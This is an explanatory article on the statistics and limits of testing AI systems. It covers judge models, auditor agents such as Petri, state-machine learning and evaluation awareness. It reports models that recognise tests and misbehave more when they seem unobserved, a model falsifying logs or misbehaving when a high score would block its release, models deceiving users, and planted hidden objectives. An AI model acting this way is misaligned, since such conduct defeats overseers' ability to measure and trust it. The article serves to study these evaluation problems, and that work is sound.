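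Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this works for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One example is the PSPACE-complete problem Yannakakis describes, deciding whether some fixed input sequence identifies the unknown starting state of a machine whose table the tester has. A tester who could never search all the sequences could still get a reliable answer from a supercomputer whose owner they don't trust.

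The verifier in an interactive proof is given the whole problem, such as both networks or the machine's full table, but a black-box tester doesn't have the system's table. The manufacturer could supply a table and prove theorems about it without showing that it describes the device. To check whether it does, the tester needs data from the device itself.

### Verifying a learned model

Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to learning from data in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). As Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto describe the idea in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), a weak verifier works with a powerful but untrusted prover to find a good hypothesis from some class, meaning one whose error is close to the lowest in that class. The verifier should need fewer labelled examples than it would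 to learn alone, and a dishonest prover should not be able to make it accept a bad hypothesis.

The verifier can easily check the error of a hypothesis that the prover offers. If the prover claims an error of 5%, the verifier can estimate the true error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 18,400 random examples, however complicated the hypothesis is. It is harder to check that no other hypothesis in the class has a much lower error. An error of 5% is poor if another hypothesis has an error of 1%, and the prover may have a reason not to disclose the better one.

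Goldwasser and her co-authors found a class for which verification takes far fewer examples than learning. For another class, the prover has to choose queries but the verifier needs only random examples, so a tester who can only watch a system can check a model that someone else learned by experimenting on it. They also found a class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning, so a prover doesn't always save the verifier much data.

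A verifier of this kind has to collect some examples that the prover hasn't tampered with, and the guarantee covers the average error on the distribution those examples come from. A rare trigger can go undetected, as it can with Angluin's random tests. The prover also has to take part, so if the system's owner refuses, the tester can only use ordinary queries.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

A tester can also settle for the weaker claim that no observer of a certain power could tell the system's outputs from acceptable ones. Bun and colleagues formalize this for distributions, using a class of rules that each accept or reject a single sample. They define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between a rule's acceptance rates on the two.

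In one example, a researcher has a record of 100 yes-or-no features for each patient with a disease. The researcher wants to know whether these patients differ from the general population, in which every combination of features is equally common. Testing for every possible difference takes on the order of 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, records.

Suppose the researcher cares only about the roughly 41 million simple rules that look at no more than three features. The researcher can compare each rule's rate among the patients with its rate in the population, and raise the alarm if any rule's two rates differ by more than five percentage points. By a standard calculation, 4,246 records are enough to catch any rule with a gap of more than ten points, with 95% confidence and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number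 of rules, so even very large classes can be tested with a manageable number of records. Bun and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is enough for a class containing every circuit up to a given polynomial size.

Testing takes computing time as well as samples. A computer can easily go through 41 million rules, but it can't feasibly go through every circuit of moderate size. Some of Bun and colleagues' general methods need fewer samples but no less time.

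They also use the idea to explain a type of learning in which the learner may refuse to answer. Many fast learning methods work only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, and no finite sample can confirm that they do. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed that the learner should produce a good hypothesis or report that the assumption has failed. This is possible because the inputs only need to be close enough to a bell curve that the rules relevant to the task can't distinguish the two, and a learner can test that.

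The weaker claim leaves out patterns that simple rules can't detect. Suppose every patient in the sample has an even number of features, but the records are otherwise random. Any 99 features are then perfectly random, and so are any three, so every simple rule gives the same rate as in the general population. The researcher concludes there is no difference. Someone who counted the features in each record would see the pattern after about ten patients, since ten even counts in a row happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

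So the claim is useful only if the people and programs that will later deal with the system are no more capable than the class of rules in the test. That is reasonable to assume of a doctor who will apply a three-question checklist, but not when someone has hidden behaviour on purpose. Whoever planted it knows something the tester doesn't and can easily tell the outputs apart.

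## Letting a learned model judge the answers or choose the questions

Someone usually has to read a language model's answer to decide whether it is acceptable, whereas anyone who knows how a turnstile should work can easily spot a wrong output. Reading 10,000 transcripts (records of test conversations) at five minutes each would take one person about five months of full-time work. Testers therefore often use a judge, a learned model that labels each output or transcript, for example as acceptable or faulty. They may also use an auditor agent, a learned model that chooses the next query after seeing the earlier answers.

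When a learned model judges the answers, the tester reasons from its labels instead of the system's outputs, so the judge's mistakes become part of the evidence. If an auditor agent chooses the questions, the tester no longer knows how likely the tests were to hit a given fault.

### A judge can hide states

Suppose a judge labels the turnstile's outputs one at a time. A working turnstile can output N, "locked" or "free", so the judge labels all three as acceptable. A tester who sees only the labels gets "acceptable" after every input and can't distinguish the turnstile from a machine with one state. The tester can no longer use a push to find out whether the turnstile is locked, and can't tell the turnstile that swallows a coin from the correct one. L# would stop at a one-state model if the tester ran it on these labels, and that model would correctly describe the combined turnstile and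 judge that the tester observed.

A judge that reads whole transcripts can do better. If it takes into account that a push after a coin should open the bar, it can label N, free, N, locked as a faulty response to cpcp. But the tester is relying on the judge to keep track of the turnstile's state, and a judge that loses track in a long transcript merges states again.

An inconsistent judge has the opposite effect. If it accepts a transcript once and rejects an identical one later, the tester may conclude that two histories lead to different states when they lead to the same one. With a learned judge, apartness requires deterministic labels as well as deterministic outputs. Raw outputs are worth keeping because the tester can relabel them with a better judge.

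### Counting rare faults with an imperfect judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty transcripts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of good transcripts that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.1% of 10,000 transcripts are faulty, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. On average, the result is:

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
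| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of the transcripts, roughly ten times the true fault rate, and only 7% of its flags are real faults.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its quality. This judge labels about 99.0% of the transcripts correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label about 99.9% correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can agree with people at any rate from 50% to just under 100% and still not help estimate a system's score.

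With 100 false alarms in 10,000 transcripts, a long run without any flags is almost impossible. In practice, someone reads the flagged transcripts, and the run counts as clean if none of them is really faulty. Each test then exposes a fault of rate ε with probability 0.8ε, so the 95% bound after n clean tests rises from about 3/n to about 3/(0.8n). For 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, and about 3,750 tests are needed to return it to 0.1%.

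This is a minor drawback if the sensitivity really is 80%. But testers can measure sensitivity only on faults that someone has already found. If the judge caught eight out of ten known faults, its true sensitivity could be as low as 49%, at 95% confidence. Sensitivity is also an average over different kinds of fault. A judge might catch every insult but miss every wrong drug dose, and then no number of tests in which it reported no fault would put an upper limit on the rate of wrong doses.

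### Correcting the judge's count

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the count. If the true fault rate is θ, the share of transcripts that the judge flags is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper on measurement error. In the example, p is 1.079%, and the formula gives 0.00079/0.79 = 0.1%, the true rate.

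When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the tester had measured the specificity as 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate would be −0.03%. To measure the specificity with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, people would have to read about 40,000 good transcripts, four times as many as the whole test contains.

The tester can do much less work by reading the 108 flagged transcripts, finding the eight real faults and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8. This gives the correct total of ten without using the specificity. But the tester still needs to know the sensitivity, and the two faults the judge missed are somewhere among the 9,892 unflagged transcripts.

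*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen estimator when comparing reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews were similar, and the researchers used 164 labelled pairs to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the estimated false-alarm rate depends on three pairs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, but they had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

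### When people should just do the labelling

Testers who use human labels to calibrate a judge could instead use them to measure the system directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out which use gives the more precise result.

One of Lee and colleagues' example judges recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts half of a very large set of answers, correcting for its errors gives an estimate that a third are correct. If people labelled 200 answers to calibrate the judge, 100 of each type, the 95% confidence interval would be about 21 percentage points wide by their formula. If people instead labelled 200 random answers from the test itself and ignored the judge, the interval would be only about 13 points wide.

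When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibration can be the better use of the labels only if both are above about 85%. At 90%, it is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a fault rate of 0.1%, both would have to be above 99.9%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for calibration to be better. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

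Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's overall bias without separating the two types of error. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 more, people find faults in 15%, but the judge flags 19%. The judge overcounts by four points in the sample, so the tester subtracts four points from 20% to estimate a fault rate of 16%. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight if its labels are uninformative. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

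Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator still works if faults are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case, so its labelled sample should come from the same source as the test.

But the judge's error rates may change from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3.

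J is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies any error in the calibration. In the biology case, Fiedler found that using the same calibration for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Calibrating separately for each model avoids this bias but needs more human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate, and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

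### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They assume that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly, which is typical when testers use an older model to evaluate a new one. Under that assumption, the tester needs at least half as many human labels as without the judge, even if the judge provides unlimited labels.

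The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on statistical precision, to show that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. With that method, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed one half for any judge that fits the assumption, so each human label is worth at most two.

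Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers, so it makes 50 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers and also 50 correct ones, so only half its rejections are right. Then ρ² is about 0.47, and each human label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. When the judge's agreement rate equals the system's score, as it does here, this best-case value is always twice the score, so it gets close to two only when the system is nearly perfect.

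For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, ρ² is only about 0.06 when the fault rate is 0.1%. With this judge, 1,000 human labels estimate the fault rate about as precisely as 1,060 human labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of human labels that existing models could save when used as judges on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the judge could save less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the saving sometimes came close to half but never reached it. On TruthfulQA it stayed below half even when the strongest model they considered judged the weakest. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels increased the saving, but on MMLU it was still below half when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger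 Claude 3.5.

These models are now old, but the theorem concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so it also applies to newer judges that are no more accurate than the systems they judge. The limit is higher for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label can be worth up to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with Freivalds's test for matrix products.

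The limit also assumes that people label a random sample. Reading only the flagged transcripts doesn't meet that assumption, which is why it could save so much work in the earlier example. Dividing the test into groups and sampling from each can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments it rarely made one label worth more than two when the system tested was a leading model.

Without correction, a weaker judge can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. System A answers those questions and half of the rest correctly, for a true score of 90%, while system B answers every question correctly. If the tester uses the judge's answers as the key, A scores 90% and B only 80%, because B is marked wrong on every question the judge got wrong.

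### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge is least useful where it shares the system's errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

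Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge from a different company may therefore still be biased. The researchers also found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

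Shared errors also make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by pairing each of five small open models with two prompts, then asked them to choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten provided about as much as 3.5 independent judges would.

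GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at about 92% on one of the datasets, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Unlike in the earlier study, leading models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the independent information. But the three strongest judges still had the most accurate majority vote on that dataset, so diversity alone isn't a good basis for choosing a panel.

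A second judge may therefore catch fewer missed faults than a tester would expect. If two judges each miss 20% of faults independently, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 13% do. Hossain and colleagues measured errors in choosing between answers, so the correlation for missed faults could be different.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and a decision model from a second company showed similar patterns. The researchers couldn't tell whether the overlap came from shared training, the wording of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

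### When an auditor agent chooses the queries

An auditor agent can find faults that random queries would almost certainly miss. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only if a conversation passes through three harmless-looking topics in the right order, which happens in one random conversation in 100,000. A tester who runs 3,000 random conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing the fault. If the model's refusals weaken after the first topic, an agent that notices this might need only a few dozen attempts. The tester couldn't tell from the transcript how often users will encounter the fault.

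If the agent finds nothing, the clean-run bound doesn't apply, just as it doesn't for targeted queries. An agent that never asks about medicine will never find a fault in the model's medical answers, however many conversations it holds. What the agent can miss depends on its habits, which may be hard to describe.

The tester can still bound how often an agent's audits would find a fault. If the agent carries out 100 independent audits from the same instructions and finds no faults, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 3% of further audits of this kind would find one. This bound does not apply to conversations with users. Researchers can also run the agent on models with planted faults, as in auditing games, to learn what it tends to miss.

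Some agents can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message, which no user can do. This is more flexible than a reset because the agent can explore several branches of the observation tree without repeating the inputs that lead to them. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a bad answer, an agent that tries 50 times will get at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. A tester who counts all 50 attempts as one conversation will greatly overestimate the fault rate.

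An agent may also be able to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This can put the model in a state that no user's message would produce. A bad continuation shows what the model does from that state, but the tester has to find out separately whether the model can enter it in normal use.

### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that combines an auditor agent with a judge. It works in three steps:

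1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor agent plays the users and the surroundings of the model under test. According to Anthropic, it can send messages, set the model's instructions, invent software tools and their results, roll back the conversation, and begin the model's replies.
3. A judge first extracts important passages from the transcript, then scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

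In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models served as both auditors and judges, in all 25 pairings, so each tested model had 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

The 2,775 scores aren't independent, because five judges scored each transcript and five auditors used each instruction. Treating them as separate observations would be the mistake Hossain and colleagues warn about. In their experiments, counting every vote separately made a difference between answers look statistically significant in up to 28% of samples where counting each pair of answers once did not.

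An agent's searches can suggest what to test, and controlled comparisons can then show which factors matter. One of Anthropic's experiments combined the two well. While reading Petri's transcripts, researchers saw models report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations the models worked for. They then varied four factors that might cause this in controlled tests. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they had been told to act independently and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Some also reported harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

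Anthropic also examined the judges and auditors. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 gave itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest score. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with that of the model it was testing in about 10% of transcripts. The auditors' messages contained almost six times as many questions as real users' messages, and the word "curious" was 233 times as common.

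Anthropic lists several limits of Petri. Many scenarios contain clues that they are artificial, people still have to supply good ideas for scenarios, and the auditor can't convincingly simulate complicated software. The judge can miss subtle problems and flag harmless behaviour. Average scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, although comparisons between models are generally informative. Anthropic advises researchers to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have read themselves, and says that Petri does not replace careful human review.

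Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It has more than 170 built-in seed instructions. IT Brief Australia reports that Anthropic has also linked Petri to Bloom, a tool for testing particular behaviours in more depth. More scenarios and deeper tests can find more faults, but an audit that finds none still doesn't establish the model's error rate.

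### Checks before trusting a judge

- Give the judge pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the system behaved correctly, such as the two possible responses to cpcp. If both get the same label, the judge can't detect that fault.
- Have the judge label the same transcripts twice. A high rate of disagreement means that single labels are unreliable, though a consistent judge may still be consistently wrong.
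- Measure sensitivity and specificity separately on transcripts that people have labelled. Include every type of fault that matters, adding artificial examples of those that are too rare to collect.
- When comparing systems, measure J for each one. If the values clearly differ, calibrate separately. If they look similar but the samples are small, the error rates may still differ.
- Compare several judges' mistakes on the labelled transcripts. Agreement among judges on unlabelled ones may only mean that they share an error.
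- Read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge didn't flag. If 300 contain no faults, at most about 1% of the unflagged transcripts are faulty, with 95% confidence. This can reveal that a judge is missing common faults, but it is far too small a sample to check for a fault rate of 0.1%.
- Fix the judge's version, instructions and threshold before the final test. If any of them changes afterwards, measure the error rates again.

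## Testing a language model that may know it is being tested

A good judge can establish what a language model did in one conversation. To draw conclusions about other conversations, the tester also needs to know the model's state and how to return to it.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produced, normally stay fixed while people use it. Its context changes, and includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results from any software tools and the model's own replies. The network's internal values follow from the weights and the context, so they are not a separate part of the state. For a model that only chats, the state is therefore the text so far.

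A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> contexts of ten tokens. Two contexts are equivalent only if the model assigns the same probabilities after both, whatever text follows. An extra comma may shift those probabilities slightly. Models have a maximum context length, so the number of states is finite, but it is far too large to give a useful fault domain. The tester has to decide which differences in behaviour matter and ignore the rest.

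### When a new conversation is a reset

Starting a new conversation clears the context, but it resets the system only if nothing else carries over. Some chat services store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may have edited files, sent messages or changed a database. The provider may also have updated the weights or the hidden instructions since the last test.

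For example, suppose an agent that books deliveries keeps a file of notes. In the first conversation it enters a date in the wrong format, gets an error and writes down the correct format. In the next conversation it reads the note and makes no mistake. A tester who thinks both conversations began in the same state will attribute the difference to chance. To reset this agent, the tester has to restore the notes and everything else the agent can change from a saved copy. The tester also needs the provider's assurance that the model has not changed.

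### Telling states apart when answers vary

One push is enough to tell whether a turnstile is locked or unlocked. A language model can give different answers from the same state, so to tell two of its states apart, the tester has to compare how often each one produces a given answer.

Suppose a model refuses a request in 50 of 100 conversations after one opening message and in 35 of 100 after another. If the true refusal rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, which is fairly good evidence of a difference if the tester makes only one comparison. But a tester who compares every pair of ten openings makes 45 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false alarms even if all the openings are equivalent.

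A tester who makes many comparisons needs a stricter threshold and more conversations. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, about 220 conversations per opening are enough to detect the difference 90% of the time in a single comparison. With a threshold strict enough for 45 comparisons, the tester needs about 440 per opening. Later data can still overturn the result, whereas a witness from a deterministic machine remains valid permanently. The minimum number of states also becomes a statistical estimate.

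The tester could make the model always choose its most probable token, which removes most of the randomness. But users generally get randomly sampled answers, and Angell and colleagues found that these are sometimes harmful for requests that the model handles safely when it always chooses the most probable token.

### A small set of actions

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion sequences of two tokens. A tester who ran a thousand a second would need about four months to try them all, and more than 30,000 years to try all sequences of three. Complete test suites are therefore possible only if the tester replaces tokens with a small set of abstract actions.

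For a shop's refund agent, the actions might be giving a valid order number, giving an invalid one, asking for a refund, accepting an offer, complaining and saying goodbye. If the tester's model has five states, the W-method for k = 2 needs 5 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) = 1,295 sequences before adding the identifying inputs. Running each one 200 times to measure frequencies would take 259,000 conversations, which is expensive but possible.

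A program called a mapper turns each action into a message and sorts the replies into a few categories, often with the help of a judge. Any guarantee applies to the model and the mapper together. A complete suite covers every short sequence of the six actions, but only in the mapper's wording. If the mapper never writes in capital letters, an agent that gives refunds to anyone who does can still pass.

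### Small machines learned from networks and agents

In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used L* to extract finite-state machines from recurrent neural networks. A network of this older type reads one symbol at a time and carries a hidden vector forward, so it has a state in the same sense as a turnstile. The researchers answered output queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they divided the possible hidden vectors into regions, treated each region as a state, and compared the result with L*'s hypothesis. When the two disagreed, the researchers ran the network to find out which was wrong, then either gave L* a counterexample or split a region. The method found errors in networks that had seemed perfect on their test data, but it isn't black-box, because it uses the hidden vectors.

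*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) describes a method for systems with random behaviour that needs no such access. It extends black-box checking to Markov decision processes, in which the state and the input determine only the probability of each possible next state. The loop is the same as before, except that the program runs input sequences repeatedly to estimate these probabilities. It then calculates which strategy for choosing inputs is most likely to produce a given event, such as a communication failure. Finally, it follows that strategy many times on the real system and checks whether the event occurs as often as predicted.

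For the refund agent, the model might predict that a certain strategy gets an improper refund 20% of the time. If the strategy succeeds in 120 of 400 real conversations, or 30%, the result is five standard errors above the prediction, so the model is almost certainly wrong. Success in 84 conversations, or 21%, would be consistent with the prediction.

Shijubo and colleagues tested their program on models of embedded and networked devices. Its estimates were usually close to the true probabilities. An earlier method often got stuck on a poor strategy because it mostly collected data by following the best strategy it had found so far. They did not test language models, which would also need a mapper and whose states are much harder to identify from a few categories of output.

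A learned machine of this kind can help a tester find a bad sequence of ordinary requests. But it leaves out every input that the mapper can't produce and every difference between replies in the same category. It will probably also omit a transition that happens once in 10,000 conversations if the tester ran only 1,000.

### A state that testing switches on

Test conversations often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented companies, unusually neat dilemmas or software that responds oddly. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell from such signs that it is being tested. If the model is treated as a state machine, these signs lead it into one group of states and ordinary use leads it into another. If it behaves differently in the two groups, the tests don't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

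Signs that give away a test can affect a language model in the same way that the guard's push after every reset affects the turnstile that swallows a coin. The guard can stop pushing, but a tester may not know which signs to remove.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It commits a fault in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in the others. In 10,000 tests, it will commit about 20 faults, a rate of 0.2%. In 10,000 real conversations, it will commit about 80, a rate of 0.8%, so the tests understate the problem by a factor of four. If the model recognises 95% of tests and mistakes only 5% of real conversations, the factor is 19.

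A tester who knew these rates could correct for them if the model recognises faulty and harmless situations equally often. After 3,000 clean tests, the factor of four would raise the upper limit on the fault rate in use from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can set an upper limit.

### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and the best result for transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, counting ties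 as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They used four questions from Needham's team and 16 new ones, such as whether the conversation seemed meant to get a task done or to measure the model. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the set of up to five questions that worked best. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test".

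The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's models, the newest did best. But models that recognise tests can also mistake real use for a test. In a smaller experiment, six models read real conversations between people and coding agents, and on average they labelled about half of them as tests.

The result also depends on how the tester asks. On tests made from software bugs and professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but nearly always did when asked where the same transcripts came from. A set of questions that other researchers had chosen for one model lowered the AUROC of other models by up to 0.08.

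Scores for the real transcripts also depended on which model wrote them. This explained about 11% of the variation, and all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. OpenAI researchers had proposed making tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing its last reply and having another model write a new one. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages this way, the original writer's influence remained about as large.

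The paper treats its results as upper limits on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't notice one by itself. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts came from public collections, which probably differ from any one provider's traffic.

### What models write about tests

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how often this reasoning mentioned an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of chains of thought with such a mention rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3. A follow-up by researchers from both organisations, OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*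 (2026), adds that this part of the training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't simply mentioning alignment tests more often everywhere.

The follow-up also counted a broader type of reasoning, which the researchers call metagaming: reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming became more common on both types of test. In one scenario where the model could falsify logs, metagaming became more common even though the reasoning hardly changed in length.

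Later training had mixed effects. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of the experimental run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another scenario, where a high score on a set of questions would prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the released model had learned better motives in the log scenario or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

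Other reports describe similar patterns in newer models. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Written signs of awareness roughly doubled with the extra training. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, Anthropic says such signs were significantly more common than in earlier models. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. That figure and the 20.6% for o3 come from different tests and models, so together they don't show a trend.

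A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. A drop in how often a model mentions tests is therefore weak evidence that it has become easier to test.

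### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI edited models' reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this work, Hobbhahn says that covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks. The change was clear but far from total. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have had several motives, or that deleting the written remarks left some awareness in place.

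Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, though he adds that questions about cause and effect remain.

A black-box tester can't edit a model's reasoning or internal values, but can change one sign that the model is being tested at a time. For instance, the tester might run the same task 1,000 times with an obviously invented company and 1,000 times with a realistic one. If the model misbehaves more often with the realistic company, then how realistic the company seems affects its behaviour. If the rates are equal, the model may treat tests and real use alike, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

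Testing with exact copies of real conversations would remove this doubt, because identical contexts put the model in the same state. This is practical for a single reply to a user's question, subject to privacy. It is much harder for agents, because the tester also has to reproduce the responses of every website and program the agent might use. OpenAI says in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

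### Auditing games

Researchers can't normally check whether an audit has missed something, since they don't know what was there to find. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. A fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it. This suggests that the extra access helped, but one failure is little evidence, and the game doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

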